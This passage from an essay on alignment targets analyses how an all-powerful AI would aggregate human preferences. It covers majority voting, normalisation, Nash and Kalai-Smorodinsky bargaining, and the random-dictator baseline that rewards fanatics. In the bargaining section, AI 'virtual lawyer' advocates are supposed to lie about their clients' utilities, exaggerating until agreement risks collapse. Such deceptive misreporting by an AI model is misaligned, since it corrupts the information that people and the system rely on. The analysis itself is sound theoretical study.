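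In ordinary politics, several things limit what a majority does. Courts can strike down its laws where a constitution protects rights. Enforcing a ban costs money because police have to find offenders and prisons have to hold them. Voters who care only slightly about the ban may not want to pay for that. Members of the majority also know they may need the minority's support in a later vote. And people who are treated badly enough may revolt.

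### A united 51 per cent

Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that such checks would not carry over to an all-powerful AI. His argument uses the *Condorcet criterion*, which requires a voting rule to choose the option that beats every other option in a one-to-one vote, if there is one. This is a natural requirement because a majority would vote to replace any other choice.

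Suppose that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would mildly prefer, other things equal, that the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. This outcome beats leaving the minority alone by 51 to 49. It also beats hurting them a little, or hurting only half of them, by the same margin. Every voting rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion therefore selects it. Cederborg adds that the result is the same under a variant by Scott Garrabrant, in which people vote on lotteries over outcomes, because the winning lottery gives the majority its favourite outcome with certainty.

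How strongly people feel doesn't affect the outcome of a majority vote. If 51% of voters would each gain 1 unit of utility from a proposal and the other 49% would each lose a million, the proposal still passes.

Cederborg argues that the same majority would behave differently in ordinary politics, where nobody can oppress half the population without losing or risking anything. If a member of the majority gains 1 from the persecution but would lose 1,000 in a civil war, persecution stops being worthwhile for her once the chance of war exceeds one in a thousand. A majority that barely cares would therefore give up the idea long before the risk became serious. If an AI can carry out the persecution with no chance of successful resistance, the risk is zero, and a gain of 1 is enough to make persecution worthwhile.

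The other checks on the majority also disappear. Enforcement no longer places a noticeable burden on it, and there is no later vote in which it might need the minority's help. The obstacles that Madison relied on are gone too, because members of the majority don't have to discover their strength or trust each other with an unjust plan if an AI reads their preferences and adds up the votes.

Courts are the exception, since the AI's builders could include something like one. They might forbid the AI to torture anyone, whatever the vote. But the AI would then sometimes refuse to choose an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, so it would no longer satisfy the Condorcet criterion. Cederborg's argument leaves room for this kind of protection, but shows that it has to come from something other than the voting rule. If votes were settled by lot, a majority would no longer be certain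 to win, but people who want to harm others would gain leverage.

If members of the majority care more about fairness than about their slight wish to see others hurt, the argument doesn't apply to them, because persecution isn't their favourite outcome and they wouldn't vote for it. But the minority's safety then depends entirely on the majority's conscience, which Madison thought was a poor safeguard.

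An AI could serve humanity as a whole and still treat half of humanity like this, because a group is a different kind of thing from its members. If the rule for combining their wishes is majority voting and the majority wants persecution, there is no further person called humanity who could object. Some may expect such an objection, which Cederborg compares to a mistake about a man called Gregg and his cells. Gregg may want to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living cells behind. If an AI correctly works out what Gregg wants and then lets his cells die, it hasn't misunderstood him, because a person and a cell are also different kinds of thing.

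### How likely is a united majority?

Real majorities don't agree about everything. An example shows how this can protect minorities, and also how it can fail to.

Suppose five groups of equal size each have one practice that the other four find mildly distasteful. Members of a group lose 10 if their own practice is banned, and gain 1 for each other group's practice that is banned. If people vote on one practice at a time, every ban passes by 80 per cent to 20. Everyone then loses 10 and gains 4, which leaves them 6 worse off than if nothing had been banned.

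If people vote on whole packages of bans instead, they unanimously prefer banning nothing to banning all five practices. But banning only the first group's practice beats banning nothing by 80 to 20, banning two practices beats banning one by the same margin, and so on until all five are banned. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although no individual's do. No package beats all the others, so the Condorcet criterion does not determine which one should win.

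In ordinary politics, the five groups would have reason to agree to leave each other alone, and any group that broke the agreement would have to worry about the next vote. An AI that settled each practice with a single vote would leave all five worse off than private utopias would.

Now suppose that nobody minds anyone else's practice, except that the first four groups still dislike the fifth group's. Those 80 per cent of people like no outcome better than banning only the fifth practice, and this package beats every other in a one-to-one vote. The minority most at risk is therefore one that nearly everyone dislikes, in a society where people otherwise disagree little about how to live. The majority can disagree about politics, food or music and still unite behind the ban, as long as the AI treats the ban as a separate question.

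Extrapolating people's wishes, as CEV does, could make majorities more or less united. Madison thought differences of opinion were inevitable because people reason fallibly, so more of them might agree if an AI corrected their mistakes. That agreement could be good for the couple if disgust at gay sex depends on mistakes, and very bad if it doesn't. Cederborg also raises the possibility that many people may want to share the majority's values. A narrow majority could then grow because people wanted to belong to it.

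Evidence about present attitudes bears on this only indirectly. Some governments still punish gay sex, but their laws may not match what most citizens want. People who tell a survey interviewer that gay sex is wrong may not want it to stop everywhere, and those who do may not want anyone to suffer. Cederborg thinks it is common to value hurting others for its own sake, and gives the example of people who believe that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell. He gives no figures, and someone who believes this may think that only God should carry out the punishment.

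A majority that wants half of humanity hurt as much as possible is far-fetched, and Cederborg uses it mainly to show what the criterion permits. A majority that would prefer a particular harmless practice not to exist is much more plausible, and that is enough for the opening case, because the couple lose what they have whether or not the people who voted for the ban hate them.

### Counting how strongly people care

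The 51 per cent case is so troubling because the majority barely cares and the minority cares enormously, so a natural response is to count the strength of preferences. If each of 51 people gains 1 from persecution and each of the other 49 loses 100, the total falls by 4,849, so an AI that maximised the sum would leave the 49 alone.

This is close to Yudkowsky's reply that CEV need not be a majority vote. On Arbital, he cites Nick Bostrom's *parliamentary model*, a proposal for weighing moral theories when someone is unsure which is right. Each theory gets a limited amount of influence, and a large part of it can be used on a decision that is very important under that theory. Yudkowsky's example is cruelty to animals. Most people would probably gain very little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them almost anything else, so a small number of people who strongly object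 should be able to prevent it. Animal-rights activists would then not need to seize control of the AI.

Elections don't usually weigh how strongly voters feel, partly because voters would exaggerate. An AI that knew what people really wanted could avoid this problem, but it would still need a common scale for comparing their preferences. Utility functions have no natural unit, and the choice of scale can shift power as much as the choice of voting rule.

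*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, compares several scales by whether each gives every moral theory, or every person, an equal say. The paper focuses mainly on one person who is unsure which theory is true, though Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord expect their arguments to matter for comparisons between people too.

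The simplest scale, *range normalisation*, gives everyone's worst option 0 and their best option 1. The paper rejects it because it favours anyone who sorts nearly all options into two classes. In its example, Sophie is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation puts the lie at the bottom of the second theory's scale, so it counts as heavily there as the ten billion lives of agony do for utilitarianism. Saving her family is a tiny gain on the utilitarian scale by comparison, so Sophie has to tell the truth even though she is almost certain that utilitarianism is right.

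The same thing can happen between people. A zealot might score every world without gay sex at 1 and every world with it at 0. A gay man who also cares about his health, friends and work might lose only 0.2 from a ban. One zealot's preference would then cancel out those of five gay men, because the zealot cares about nothing else.

### One user against billions

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer *variance normalisation*. Variance measures how widely a person's scores are spread, and is the average squared distance of those scores from their mean. The AI rescales everyone's scores to have the same variance, then adds them up. The method looks fair because nobody can gain influence just by using bigger numbers.

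Cederborg noticed how rescaling everyone's scores to the same standard deviation affects a user he calls Bob, who gives the top value to one outcome and the lowest value to all the others. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted outcomes, and Bob scores one at 1 and the other 99 at 0. His mean is 0.01 and his variance is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, so his standard deviation is about 0.0995. If the AI rescales everyone to a standard deviation of 1, it divides Bob's scores by 0.0995, which puts his favourite outcome 10.05 above all the others.

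Carol, a more ordinary user, scores half of the outcomes at 1 and the other half at 0. Her standard deviation is 0.5, so after rescaling, a good outcome scores 2 more than a bad one. Suppose Carol and four other people with the same preferences all score Bob's favourite at 0. If it is chosen instead of an outcome they like, the five of them lose 10 in total. Bob gains 10.05, so his favourite is chosen.

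Bob's advantage increases with the number of outcomes. With *N* outcomes, his favourite is *N*/√(*N* − 1) above the rest, which is very close to √*N*. He can therefore outvote about √*N*/2 people like Carol.

| Number of possible outcomes | Bob's lead after rescaling | People like Carol he outvotes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.05 | 5 |
| 10,000 | about 100 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | 500 |
| 2⁶⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁰) | about 17 billion | about 8.6 billion |

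68 yes-or-no questions about the future are enough to produce as many outcomes as in the last row, and an AI that arranges everything would face far more. With that many outcomes, Bob would outvote everyone else alive, even if they all thought his favourite outcome was the worst possible.

The other two scales, which measure spread without squaring, make things worse. With 100 outcomes, the scale that equalises the average difference between any two options lets Bob outvote 25 people like Carol, and the one that equalises the average distance from the median option lets him outvote 49. Range normalisation does stop Bob, since he and Carol would each have a gap of 1 and any two people like Carol could outvote him, but it brings back the problem of the zealot.

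The calculation depends on giving all outcomes equal weight. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would instead weight options by how likely a decision-maker thought they were before learning anything about the world. If Bob's favourite had a weight of 1 per cent, he would outvote only five people, however finely the AI described the other outcomes. But there is no obvious reason to give so much weight to one exact arrangement of the universe, and whoever chose the weights would decide how much power Bob gets.

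Cederborg also argues that Bob's position is unusual however we count. Bob cares most about which AI comes next, and only one exact design, built as soon as possible and given complete control, is any good to him. An ordinary person would be almost equally happy with any of an enormous number of designs, and almost equally horrified by any of an enormous number of others. Any weighting spread over the possible designs will give Bob's design a tiny share.

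Perhaps nobody is quite like Bob, although a population of billions contains some very strange minds. Even without him, a milder version of the problem remains. Someone who would be satisfied by only one outcome in a million, and finds the rest equally bad, could outvote 500 people like Carol. Variance normalisation gives hard-to-please people more influence than easy-going people.

### When strong preferences don't protect a minority

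The reply that a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones works for the 49 per cent because there are so many of them. Even with a good scale, a minority of a few thousand could still lose to eight billion people who each gained almost nothing from a ban, and a single couple would have even less chance. This is why Chang would give preferences for such a ban no weight at all.

The reply also assumes that the majority's preferences are weak. Yudkowsky's animal example is persuasive because few people have much to gain from cruelty to animals. But someone who believes that gay sex endangers people's souls may care about a ban as much as the couple do. If both sides feel equally strongly, adding up their preferences gives the same result as a vote.

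CEV's requirement of agreement could also help the couple, because strong opposition from a few people might lead the AI to leave the matter alone. In May's terms, this breaks neutrality, because a ban needs broad agreement and having no ban doesn't. The requirement protects the couple as long as leaving the matter alone lets them carry on as before. But an AI that is dividing up the universe can't leave everything as it was, so someone has to specify what each person gets if people don't agree.

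## Bargaining instead of voting

People who vote say only which outcome they prefer, but people who bargain also compare each outcome with what they would get if they failed to agree, and can refuse any agreement that would leave them worse off. Kosoy wants an AI to settle the future by a bargain among all its users. The AI would take their utility functions and calculate which agreement to carry out, without the users negotiating in person.

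### The parts of a bargaining problem

Economists describe a bargain by its feasible outcomes and its disagreement point. The *feasible outcomes* are the results the AI could bring about, each described by the utility it gives every user. They include lotteries, so an AI that could either permit or ban a practice could also permit it with a probability of 30 per cent. The *disagreement point* is what everyone gets if bargaining fails. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a paper on game theory and machine learning, designers have to specify this fallback for each agent but usually leave it implicit.

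A user's gain from an agreement is the utility it gives them minus their utility at the disagreement point. Nobody accepts a negative gain, which rules out any outcome that gives someone less utility than the disagreement point does. A *bargaining solution* is a rule for choosing one of the remaining outcomes.

Bargaining can produce better results than voting because it settles all the issues together. In the earlier example of five groups, separate votes banned every group's practice and left everyone worse off. Suppose the groups bargain instead, and all would lose equally if they failed to agree. A solution that treats groups in identical positions alike must leave all five equally well off, and the best such outcome is to ban nothing.

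People who want different things can gain even more. In an example from *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), two people at first have to divide everything in the same proportion, and each gets half. They then learn that what they are dividing has two separate parts. If one person cares only about the first part and the other only about the second, each can have everything they want, and both payoffs double.

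### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains. If one outcome gives Alice a gain of 9 and Bob a gain of 2, the product is 18. An outcome that gives them 5 each has a product of 25, so under Nash's proposal they should choose it over the first, even though their total gain is smaller.

Nash derived the product from four conditions, or axioms, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* restates his result that no other rule meets all of them:

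- **Pareto optimality.** The solution leaves no Pareto improvement unused.
- **Symmetry.** If the users are in identical positions, they get the same.
- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying one user's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change which outcome the rule selects.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing outcomes that the rule didn't select doesn't change which one it selects.

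The Nash solution is attractive for an AI with billions of users because it is scale invariant, so it avoids the dispute over which common scale to use when adding up utilities. If all of Bob's utilities become ten times larger, every product does too, and the same outcome still ranks first.

The last axiom is harder to accept. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten star systems, each worth 1 to whoever gets it, and will get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution gives them five each. Now suppose Bob has no use for more than five. They still get five each, because Bob has lost only outcomes that the rule wouldn't have selected. But he might have used those outcomes to bargain, by offering to drop his most lopsided demands if Alice dropped hers.

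### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms singles out a different solution for two people. Each person's best attainable gain is the most they could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. The rule gives both people the same share of their own best gain and makes that share as large as possible. When Bob has no use for more than five star systems, his best gain is 5 and Alice's is 10. Alice then gets six and two-thirds and Bob gets three and one-third, which is two-thirds of each person's best.

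Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced the fourth with *monotonicity*. Suppose new outcomes appear so that, for each amount Alice might get, Bob can get at least as much as before, while Alice's best attainable gain stays the same. Monotonicity requires that Bob not end up worse off.

The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose Alice and Bob can choose an outcome worth 10 to her and 0 to him, one worth 0 to her and 10 to him, one worth 7.5 to each, or any lottery over these. Both solutions give them 7.5 each. Then an outcome worth 10 to Alice and 7 to Bob becomes available. The product of their two values is 70, compared with 56.25 for the old choice, so the Nash solution selects the new outcome, and Bob loses 0.5 even though his opportunities improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses a lottery that gives each of them about 7.7.

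More computing power would not help an AI decide between the two solutions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls this a choice of axiom, not of optimiser. In its example, two people divide a pie. One gets utility equal to their share, and the other gets the square root of theirs, so a quarter of the pie is worth half as much to them as all of it. Someone with preferences like these avoids gambling with what they have. The Nash solution gives this cautious person a third of the pie, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 38 per cent. But Bob, who could use only five star systems, did better under Nash, so neither solution always gives more to people who are content with little.

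With more than two users, equal shares can rule out Pareto improvements. If Alice and Bob are in conflict and can each get at most 70 per cent of their best, there is no reason to hold Carol to 70 per cent as well when their dispute doesn't affect her. The natural fix is to make the smallest share as large as possible, then raise the others where this can be done without lowering any smaller share. Kosoy describes the solution roughly this way, as maximising a minimum over all users.

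### Death as the disagreement point

Kosoy proposed treating everyone's death as the outcome if the bargain fails. She thought this was natural, assuming that an unaligned AI will kill everyone if people don't build an aligned one. This choice guarantees every user an outcome at least as good, by their own preferences, as death. That is a low standard, but majority rule doesn't meet it, since a united 51 per cent could vote for something the other 49 per cent find worse than dying.

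Using the present situation as the disagreement point would make most bargaining impossible. If a practice is already banned, the ban's supporters lose from any agreement that only lifts it, so they refuse and the ban stays. If the practice is legal, the people who engage in it can likewise refuse a ban. But if the disagreement point is death, almost everyone gains from almost any agreement, and they can bargain over how to divide the gains.

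The assumption that everyone dies if the users fail to agree is still partly a stipulation. If one user out of eight billion rejected every proposal, the people running the AI would probably not let everyone die. The disagreement point matters mainly as the baseline from which the AI measures gains, and a different baseline would give different answers. Kosoy herself mentioned an alternative in which a user chosen at random decides everything.

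This disagreement point also lets each user block the whole settlement. Most people could not credibly threaten to do so over a stranger's practice, because they would die too. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, though, because an agreement can leave someone with a terrible life that is still better than death.

### Ten people and one practice

Suppose an AI has only ten users. Erin wants to engage in some practice, and the other nine would rather it didn't happen anywhere.

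| Outcome | Each of the nine | Erin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice permitted | 9 | 10 | 91 |
| Practice banned | 10 | 4 | 94 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ban wins the vote 9 to 1. It also gives the higher total utility, 94 to 91, because the other nine people's small losses from the practice add up to more than the 6 Erin would lose from a ban.

For the bargaining solutions, let *p* be the probability that the AI permits the practice. Each opponent then expects 10 − *p*, and Erin expects 4 + 6*p*. Disagreement gives everyone 0, so these are also their gains from agreement.

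The Nash solution chooses *p* to maximise the product of all ten gains:

(10 − *p*)⁹ × (4 + 6*p*)

As *p* rises, Erin's gain grows at a proportional rate of 6/(4 + 6*p*), while each opponent's gain shrinks at a proportional rate of 1/(10 − *p*). The product is largest when Erin's rate equals the nine opponents' rates added together:

6/(4 + 6*p*) = 9/(10 − *p*)

60 − 6*p* = 36 + 54*p*

*p* = 24/60 = 0.4

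So the AI permits the practice with a probability of 40 per cent. Erin expects 6.4 and each opponent 9.6.

If *n* people oppose the practice instead of nine, the same steps give *p* = (30 − 2*n*)/(3(*n* + 1)). With five or fewer opponents, the formula gives more than 1, so the AI always permits the practice. With 15 or more, the formula gives zero or less, so the AI never permits it.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution equalises shares. Each opponent's best attainable gain is 10, when the AI bans the practice, and Erin's is also 10, when the AI permits it:

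(10 − *p*)/10 = (4 + 6*p*)/10

6 = 7*p*

*p* = 6/7

Everyone then expects about 9.14, or 91 per cent of their best. The number of opponents doesn't affect this result, because adding another person with the same share doesn't change the smallest share.

| Opponents | Vote | Sum | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Bans | Permits | Always permits | Permits with probability 6/7 |
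| 6 | Bans | Tie | Permits with probability 6/7 | Permits with probability 6/7 |
| 9 | Bans | Bans | Permits with probability 0.4 | Permits with probability 6/7 |
| 12 | Bans | Bans | Permits with probability 0.15 | Permits with probability 6/7 |
| 15 or more | Bans | Bans | Never permits | Permits with probability 6/7 |

A lottery is less reassuring when the AI draws only once, because under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution Erin then has a one in seven chance of losing the practice for ever. Without lotteries, the Nash solution bans the practice when there are nine opponents, because the product is 10⁹ × 4, or 4 billion, if it is banned and 9⁹ × 10, or about 3.87 billion, if it is permitted. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution permits it in the same case, because the smallest share is 90 per cent with the practice and 40 per cent without it.

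### What the example assumes

The sums of 91 and 94 are meaningful only if everyone's numbers are on a common scale. If the AI doubled all of Erin's numbers, the sum would favour permitting the practice by 101 to 98. A rule that equalised raw gains instead of shares would also depend on the units. After the doubling, it would permit the practice with a probability of only 2/13. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky answers would stay at 0.4 and 6/7.

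They do depend on how each person compares the two outcomes with death. For example, an opponent who gets 9 with the practice and 10 without it feels much more than mild distaste, because they are indifferent between living with the practice and taking a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of banning it and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Erin would be indifferent between a ban and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of death.

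If her opponents object less strongly, Erin is protected from a small majority but not from a very large one. Suppose each opponent loses only 0.001 from the practice. To get rid of it, each would accept about a one in ten thousand chance of everyone dying. Under Nash, 15,000 such opponents are enough to ban it completely. With eight billion opponents, a complete ban would require each to accept a risk of only about one in five billion.

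Under Nash, the outcome depends on the ratio of opponents to people who want the practice. If a twentieth of all users want it as much as Erin does, and every opponent loses 0.1, the AI always permits it. A large minority therefore does fairly well under Nash in the opening case, but a single couple whose tastes nobody else shares gets little help from it.

Kalai-Smorodinsky protects the couple because it ignores how many people are on each side, but this can also work against them. Suppose millions of people want the practice as much as Erin does, and one person loses 6 from it instead of 1. Setting 10 − 6*p* equal to 4 + 6*p* gives *p* = 1/2, so one opponent cuts everyone's chance to 50 per cent. Kosoy told a critic that the bargaining system favours large groups over small ones, but in this example that is true only of Nash. Partly because of such cases, she considered leaving the most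 extreme users out of the bargain.

Neither solution gives Erin an own-life veto. Both count the opponents' preferences about how she lives, and reduce her chance because of them.

### A person whom millions want to mistreat

Kosoy worried that Nash bargaining would produce bad outcomes for famous or infamous people if millions of others wanted to do something unpleasant to them. She expected these people to end up with something better than death but perhaps worse than a private utopia, and thought the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would do better.

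Suppose a million people each get 10 if the AI mistreats a hated man and 9.99 if it leaves him alone. He gets 10 if it leaves him alone and 0 if it mistreats him, because mistreatment is as bad for him as death. Let *p* now be the probability that the AI leaves him alone. The Nash bargaining solution maximises (10 − 0.01*p*) raised to the millionth power and multiplied by 10*p*. This product is largest when *p* is about 0.001, so the man has about one chance in a thousand of a decent life. His expected gain can't be exactly zero, because the product would then be zero, but it can come extremely close.

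The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule sets 10 − 0.01*p* equal to 10*p*, so *p* is about 0.999. The rule improves the smallest share first, so making a million people slightly happier can't compensate for leaving one person with almost nothing.

The main exception Kosoy allowed for was an enormous difference between people's best attainable gains. Someone who wants the whole universe arranged in one particular way might value a private utopia at only 1 per cent of the best attainable outcome, while most other people might value theirs at 99 per cent. A rule that raises the smallest share would then keep taking from everyone else to help this person, and could push the others well below Kosoy's lower bound.

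### Claiming that an outcome is worse than death

All these calculations use people's real utilities. Kosoy pointed out that bargaining gives users a reason to misrepresent them. Even an AI that could learn one cooperative person's preferences perfectly might have trouble learning them once that person was competing with others over the result.

Erin can do better by lying. If she says that life under a ban would be no better than death, the AI uses 0 instead of 4 for that outcome. The Nash solution then always permits the practice, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution permits it with probability 10/11. She can also say that a ban would be worse than death, which makes some lotteries unacceptable and removes them from the bargain.

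Her opponents can do the same. Suppose Erin reports −20 for a ban, and the others report −20 for living with the practice. Going by these reports, Erin would accept a lottery only if it permitted the practice with a probability of at least 2/3, and the others would accept one only if that probability was at most 1/3. No lottery satisfies both conditions, so the bargain fails and everyone dies, although all ten people would have much preferred either outcome to dying.

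Kosoy proposed giving each user an AI advocate, which she called a virtual lawyer, to submit the best possible report on the user's behalf. Users would have no reason to lie to their advocates, and skilled negotiators would have no advantage. She accepted that the result would fall short of the ideal bargaining solution.

Dai replied that each advocate would have the same incentive to lie as its client. An advocate can rule out tolerable outcomes by claiming they are worse than death, which pushes the agreement towards outcomes its client likes better. If there were no risk of breakdown, a slightly bigger lie would do its client no harm, so the advocates would go on exaggerating until the added risk of breakdown cancelled out the benefit. He concluded that everyone must have some chance of dying. He compared this to an AI race, in which each participant gets the benefit of taking a risk but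 everyone shares the harm.

This argument seems right if advocates are uncertain about what the others will report. If they knew, each could exaggerate only so far that one agreement remained possible, and the bargain could still succeed. But with billions of users, a small mistake by any advocate could rule out that agreement. Dai added that a milder disagreement point might not help. If the advocates knew that failure meant something better than death, they would fear it less and lie more, which would make failure more likely.

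Kosoy agreed that advocates weren't a very satisfactory answer, and suggested other approaches:

- A less powerful AI could help to make digital copies of people's minds, which the main AI would inspect directly.
- Perfect lie detectors could enforce honesty, though they might miss self-deception.
- The AI could learn from what people did before they had any reason to mislead it, if those records contain enough information.
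- The AI could start with assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies.
- Someone might design a bargaining procedure that rewards honesty, although most known designs rely on payments of money, and there are many impossibility proofs for procedures without them.

Past behaviour would expose the lies in Erin's example fairly easily. People who say that a stranger's practice makes life worse than death have usually lived for years in a world where it happens, and have shown no sign of wanting to die. Past behaviour would be less useful for detecting smaller exaggerations, such as someone claiming to lose 2 from the practice when they lose 1.

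### Bargaining without reading utilities

Another approach ignores the strength of people's preferences. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, studied a mediator who knows only the direction in which each person would most like the outcome to change. The mediator can estimate these directions by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer, without asking by how much.

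They proved that no method limited to this information can always find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In their example, two people choose a number between 0 and 1. The first wants 0 and the second wants 1. If the first person loses utility equal to the square of the number, both solutions are 1/2. If the loss is the fourth power instead, both solutions are about 0.6, although the first person still ranks every number in the same order and wants to move in the same direction. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because it covers only multiplying someone's utilities by a positive constant or adding a constant to them.

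Gupta and colleagues propose a rule that repeatedly adjusts the outcome in the directions everyone prefers, giving more weight to people who are further from their favourite outcome. Without this weighting, the two people choosing a number would cancel each other out, and the outcome would stay wherever it started.

In one simulation, ten agents arranged themselves on a plane, and the researchers distorted the utilities of half of them without changing how those agents ranked the outcomes. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky results shifted heavily in favour of that half, while the new rule's result stayed balanced. In another test, ten simulated investors shared a fund of 5 to 50 stocks, and the mediator estimated their preferred directions from comparisons. Reaching the same accuracy took more comparisons when there were more stocks, and an AI arranging the whole future would face far more choices.

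The new rule doesn't measure gains from a disagreement point, so Erin would gain nothing by calling a ban worse than death. However, she would also gain nothing by really caring more than the others, because the rule is based only on directions and treats her loss of 6 like a loss of 1. Her case falls outside the conditions of the proofs, which require smoothly curved costs, but the rule is easy to apply to it. Nine people pull *p* towards 0 with a strength of *p* each, and Erin pulls it towards 1 with a strength of 1 − *p*. They balance when 9*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/10. Erin would have the same chance if the AI picked one of the ten at random and did what that person wanted.

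People can also lie about their favourite outcomes. Suppose three housemates use the rule to set a thermostat, and really want 18, 20 and 22 degrees. On a single scale like this, the rule picks the average, which is 20. If the third housemate claims to want 28, the average becomes 22, which is that housemate's real preference.

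## How the starting point of bargaining rewards people who want to harm others

Kosoy measured everyone's gains relative to death, but she mentioned another possible disagreement point, at which a user chosen at random decides everything. Every user has the same chance of becoming the dictator under this *random-dictator baseline*, but it gives the most power to the people who most want to hurt others. One version of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition relied on it until 2023, when Thomas Cederborg pointed out this problem.

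### A parliament that expects a lottery

This version of CEV uses Bostrom's parliamentary model to settle disagreements. Every person has a delegate who perfectly represents what that person would want after extrapolation. The delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI will do. In the form Cederborg analyses, they vote only once, on which successor AI to build, because separate votes on separate questions can produce a cycle.

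The delegates have to negotiate as if a lottery will settle the vote, so that an option with 1 per cent of the votes has a 1 per cent chance of winning. The AI won't really hold this lottery. If the delegates can't agree, each votes for their own client's favourite outcome and expects one of those votes, picked at random, to decide everything. They therefore compare every proposed deal with this random-dictator baseline.

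This looked like good protection for minorities. Suppose the united 51 per cent who would mildly enjoy persecuting everyone else each value peace at 10 and persecution at 11. If they refuse to compromise, their delegates expect a 49 per cent chance that someone from the minority will decide, with no reason to consider the majority's wishes. If that outcome is worth 0 to the majority, refusing is worth 0.51 × 11, or 5.61. Peace is worth 10, so their delegates give up the persecution at once. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg adds that even a large majority would have to negotiate to some degree with a small minority, though a smaller minority could get less.

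But the minority in this example is safe only because the majority fears what it would do if it won. The gay couple in the opening case would probably want little more than to live together undisturbed. The majority risks very little by giving them a tiny chance of deciding everything, so its delegates have little reason to offer them a deal. The random-dictator baseline therefore favours people whose decisions others would dread over harmless minorities.

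### Cederborg's objection

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg imagined a small number of fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The fanatics are not bluffing. They have a *hostile preference*, which means that they want others to come to harm for its own sake and not as a bargaining tactic. They would, however, trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The negotiation then goes as follows:

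1. The fanatics' delegates believe that every vote for the maximum punishment makes it more likely, so they will vote for it unless they get a better offer.
2. The heretics' delegates believe this too. Their clients would find even a small chance of the maximum punishment worse than a large chance of the lesser one.
3. The only way to change the fanatics' votes is for most of the heretics to support the lesser punishment.
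4. The heretics' delegates agree, because this is the best they can do for their clients, and nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment.

The AI then carries it out. If the delegates had known there would be no lottery, the heretics could have ignored the fanatics, who had far too few votes to win.

The lesser punishment can still be appalling. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics would accept even this if the AI could think of something far worse, and Cederborg considers it safe to assume that it could. The argument doesn't need such large numbers. One reader of the post suggested a version with five people, one of them a sadist, and some cake and spankings.

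Cederborg later restated the argument with a single man, Bill, who believes that every other human deserves to suffer. The more harm Bill wants to inflict, the more the others will concede to stop him, so the biggest advantage goes to whoever wants to hurt everyone else as much as possible.

The parliament rarely has this problem in its original use, where the delegates represent moral theories instead of people. Someone is unlikely to find two theories plausible if one of them aims to make things worse by the other's standards. Among billions of people, however, some are certain to want others to suffer.

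### One per cent against everyone else

Yudkowsky illustrated the objection in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone but themselves. Everyone else values heaven at 1, nothing at 0 and hell at −100. If any of the other 99 per cent would choose heaven for all, the random-dictator baseline gives each non-fanatic

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

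This is slightly worse than nothing for the other 99 per cent, so they would accept a deal that gave the fanatics the entire future and everyone else nothing, as long as the fanatics created no hell.

If fanatics make up a fraction *f* of the population, the baseline falls to zero when hell is (1 − *f*)/*f* times as bad as heaven is good.

| Share who want hell for the rest | How many times as bad as heaven is good hell must be |
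|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 |
| 1 per cent | 99 |
| 0.1 per cent | 999 |
| One in a million | 999,999 |
| One person in eight billion | about 8 billion |

If fanatics want a hell that is bad enough, everyone else will accept outcomes that are worse than nothing. Suppose heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0, and hell is 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good. If 1 per cent of people are fanatics, the baseline for everyone else is −9.01, so they would accept a punishment worth −9 as a compromise.

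People would not always get the deal they would be willing to accept, because fanatics also have something to gain from bargaining. In Yudkowsky's example, fanatics have only a 1 per cent chance of getting the hell they want if bargaining fails. Suppose there are 100 users, and the one fanatic scores hell for the others at 1, taking everything for himself at 0.5, and heaven for all at 0. The Nash solution then gives him about a 3 per cent chance of taking everything, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives him about 51 per cent. A greedy user who wanted everything for himself but had no wish to hurt anyone would get a 1 per cent chance under either solution.

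The fanatic's advantage therefore depends heavily on the bargaining rule, but neither rule removes it. Under the Nash rule, he gets everything once hell is about 9,800 times as bad as heaven is good. If the disagreement point were death, he couldn't threaten anyone with anything worse.

Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's point as more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see this, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't smart enough to implement CEV, and that humans of present intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement it anyway.

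### How many people would create a hell?

Whether sincere fanatics are too rare to matter depends on how bad a hell the AI could build. The table shows how rare they would have to be. If the AI could build a hell a million times as bad as heaven is good, one fanatic in a million would be enough to matter.

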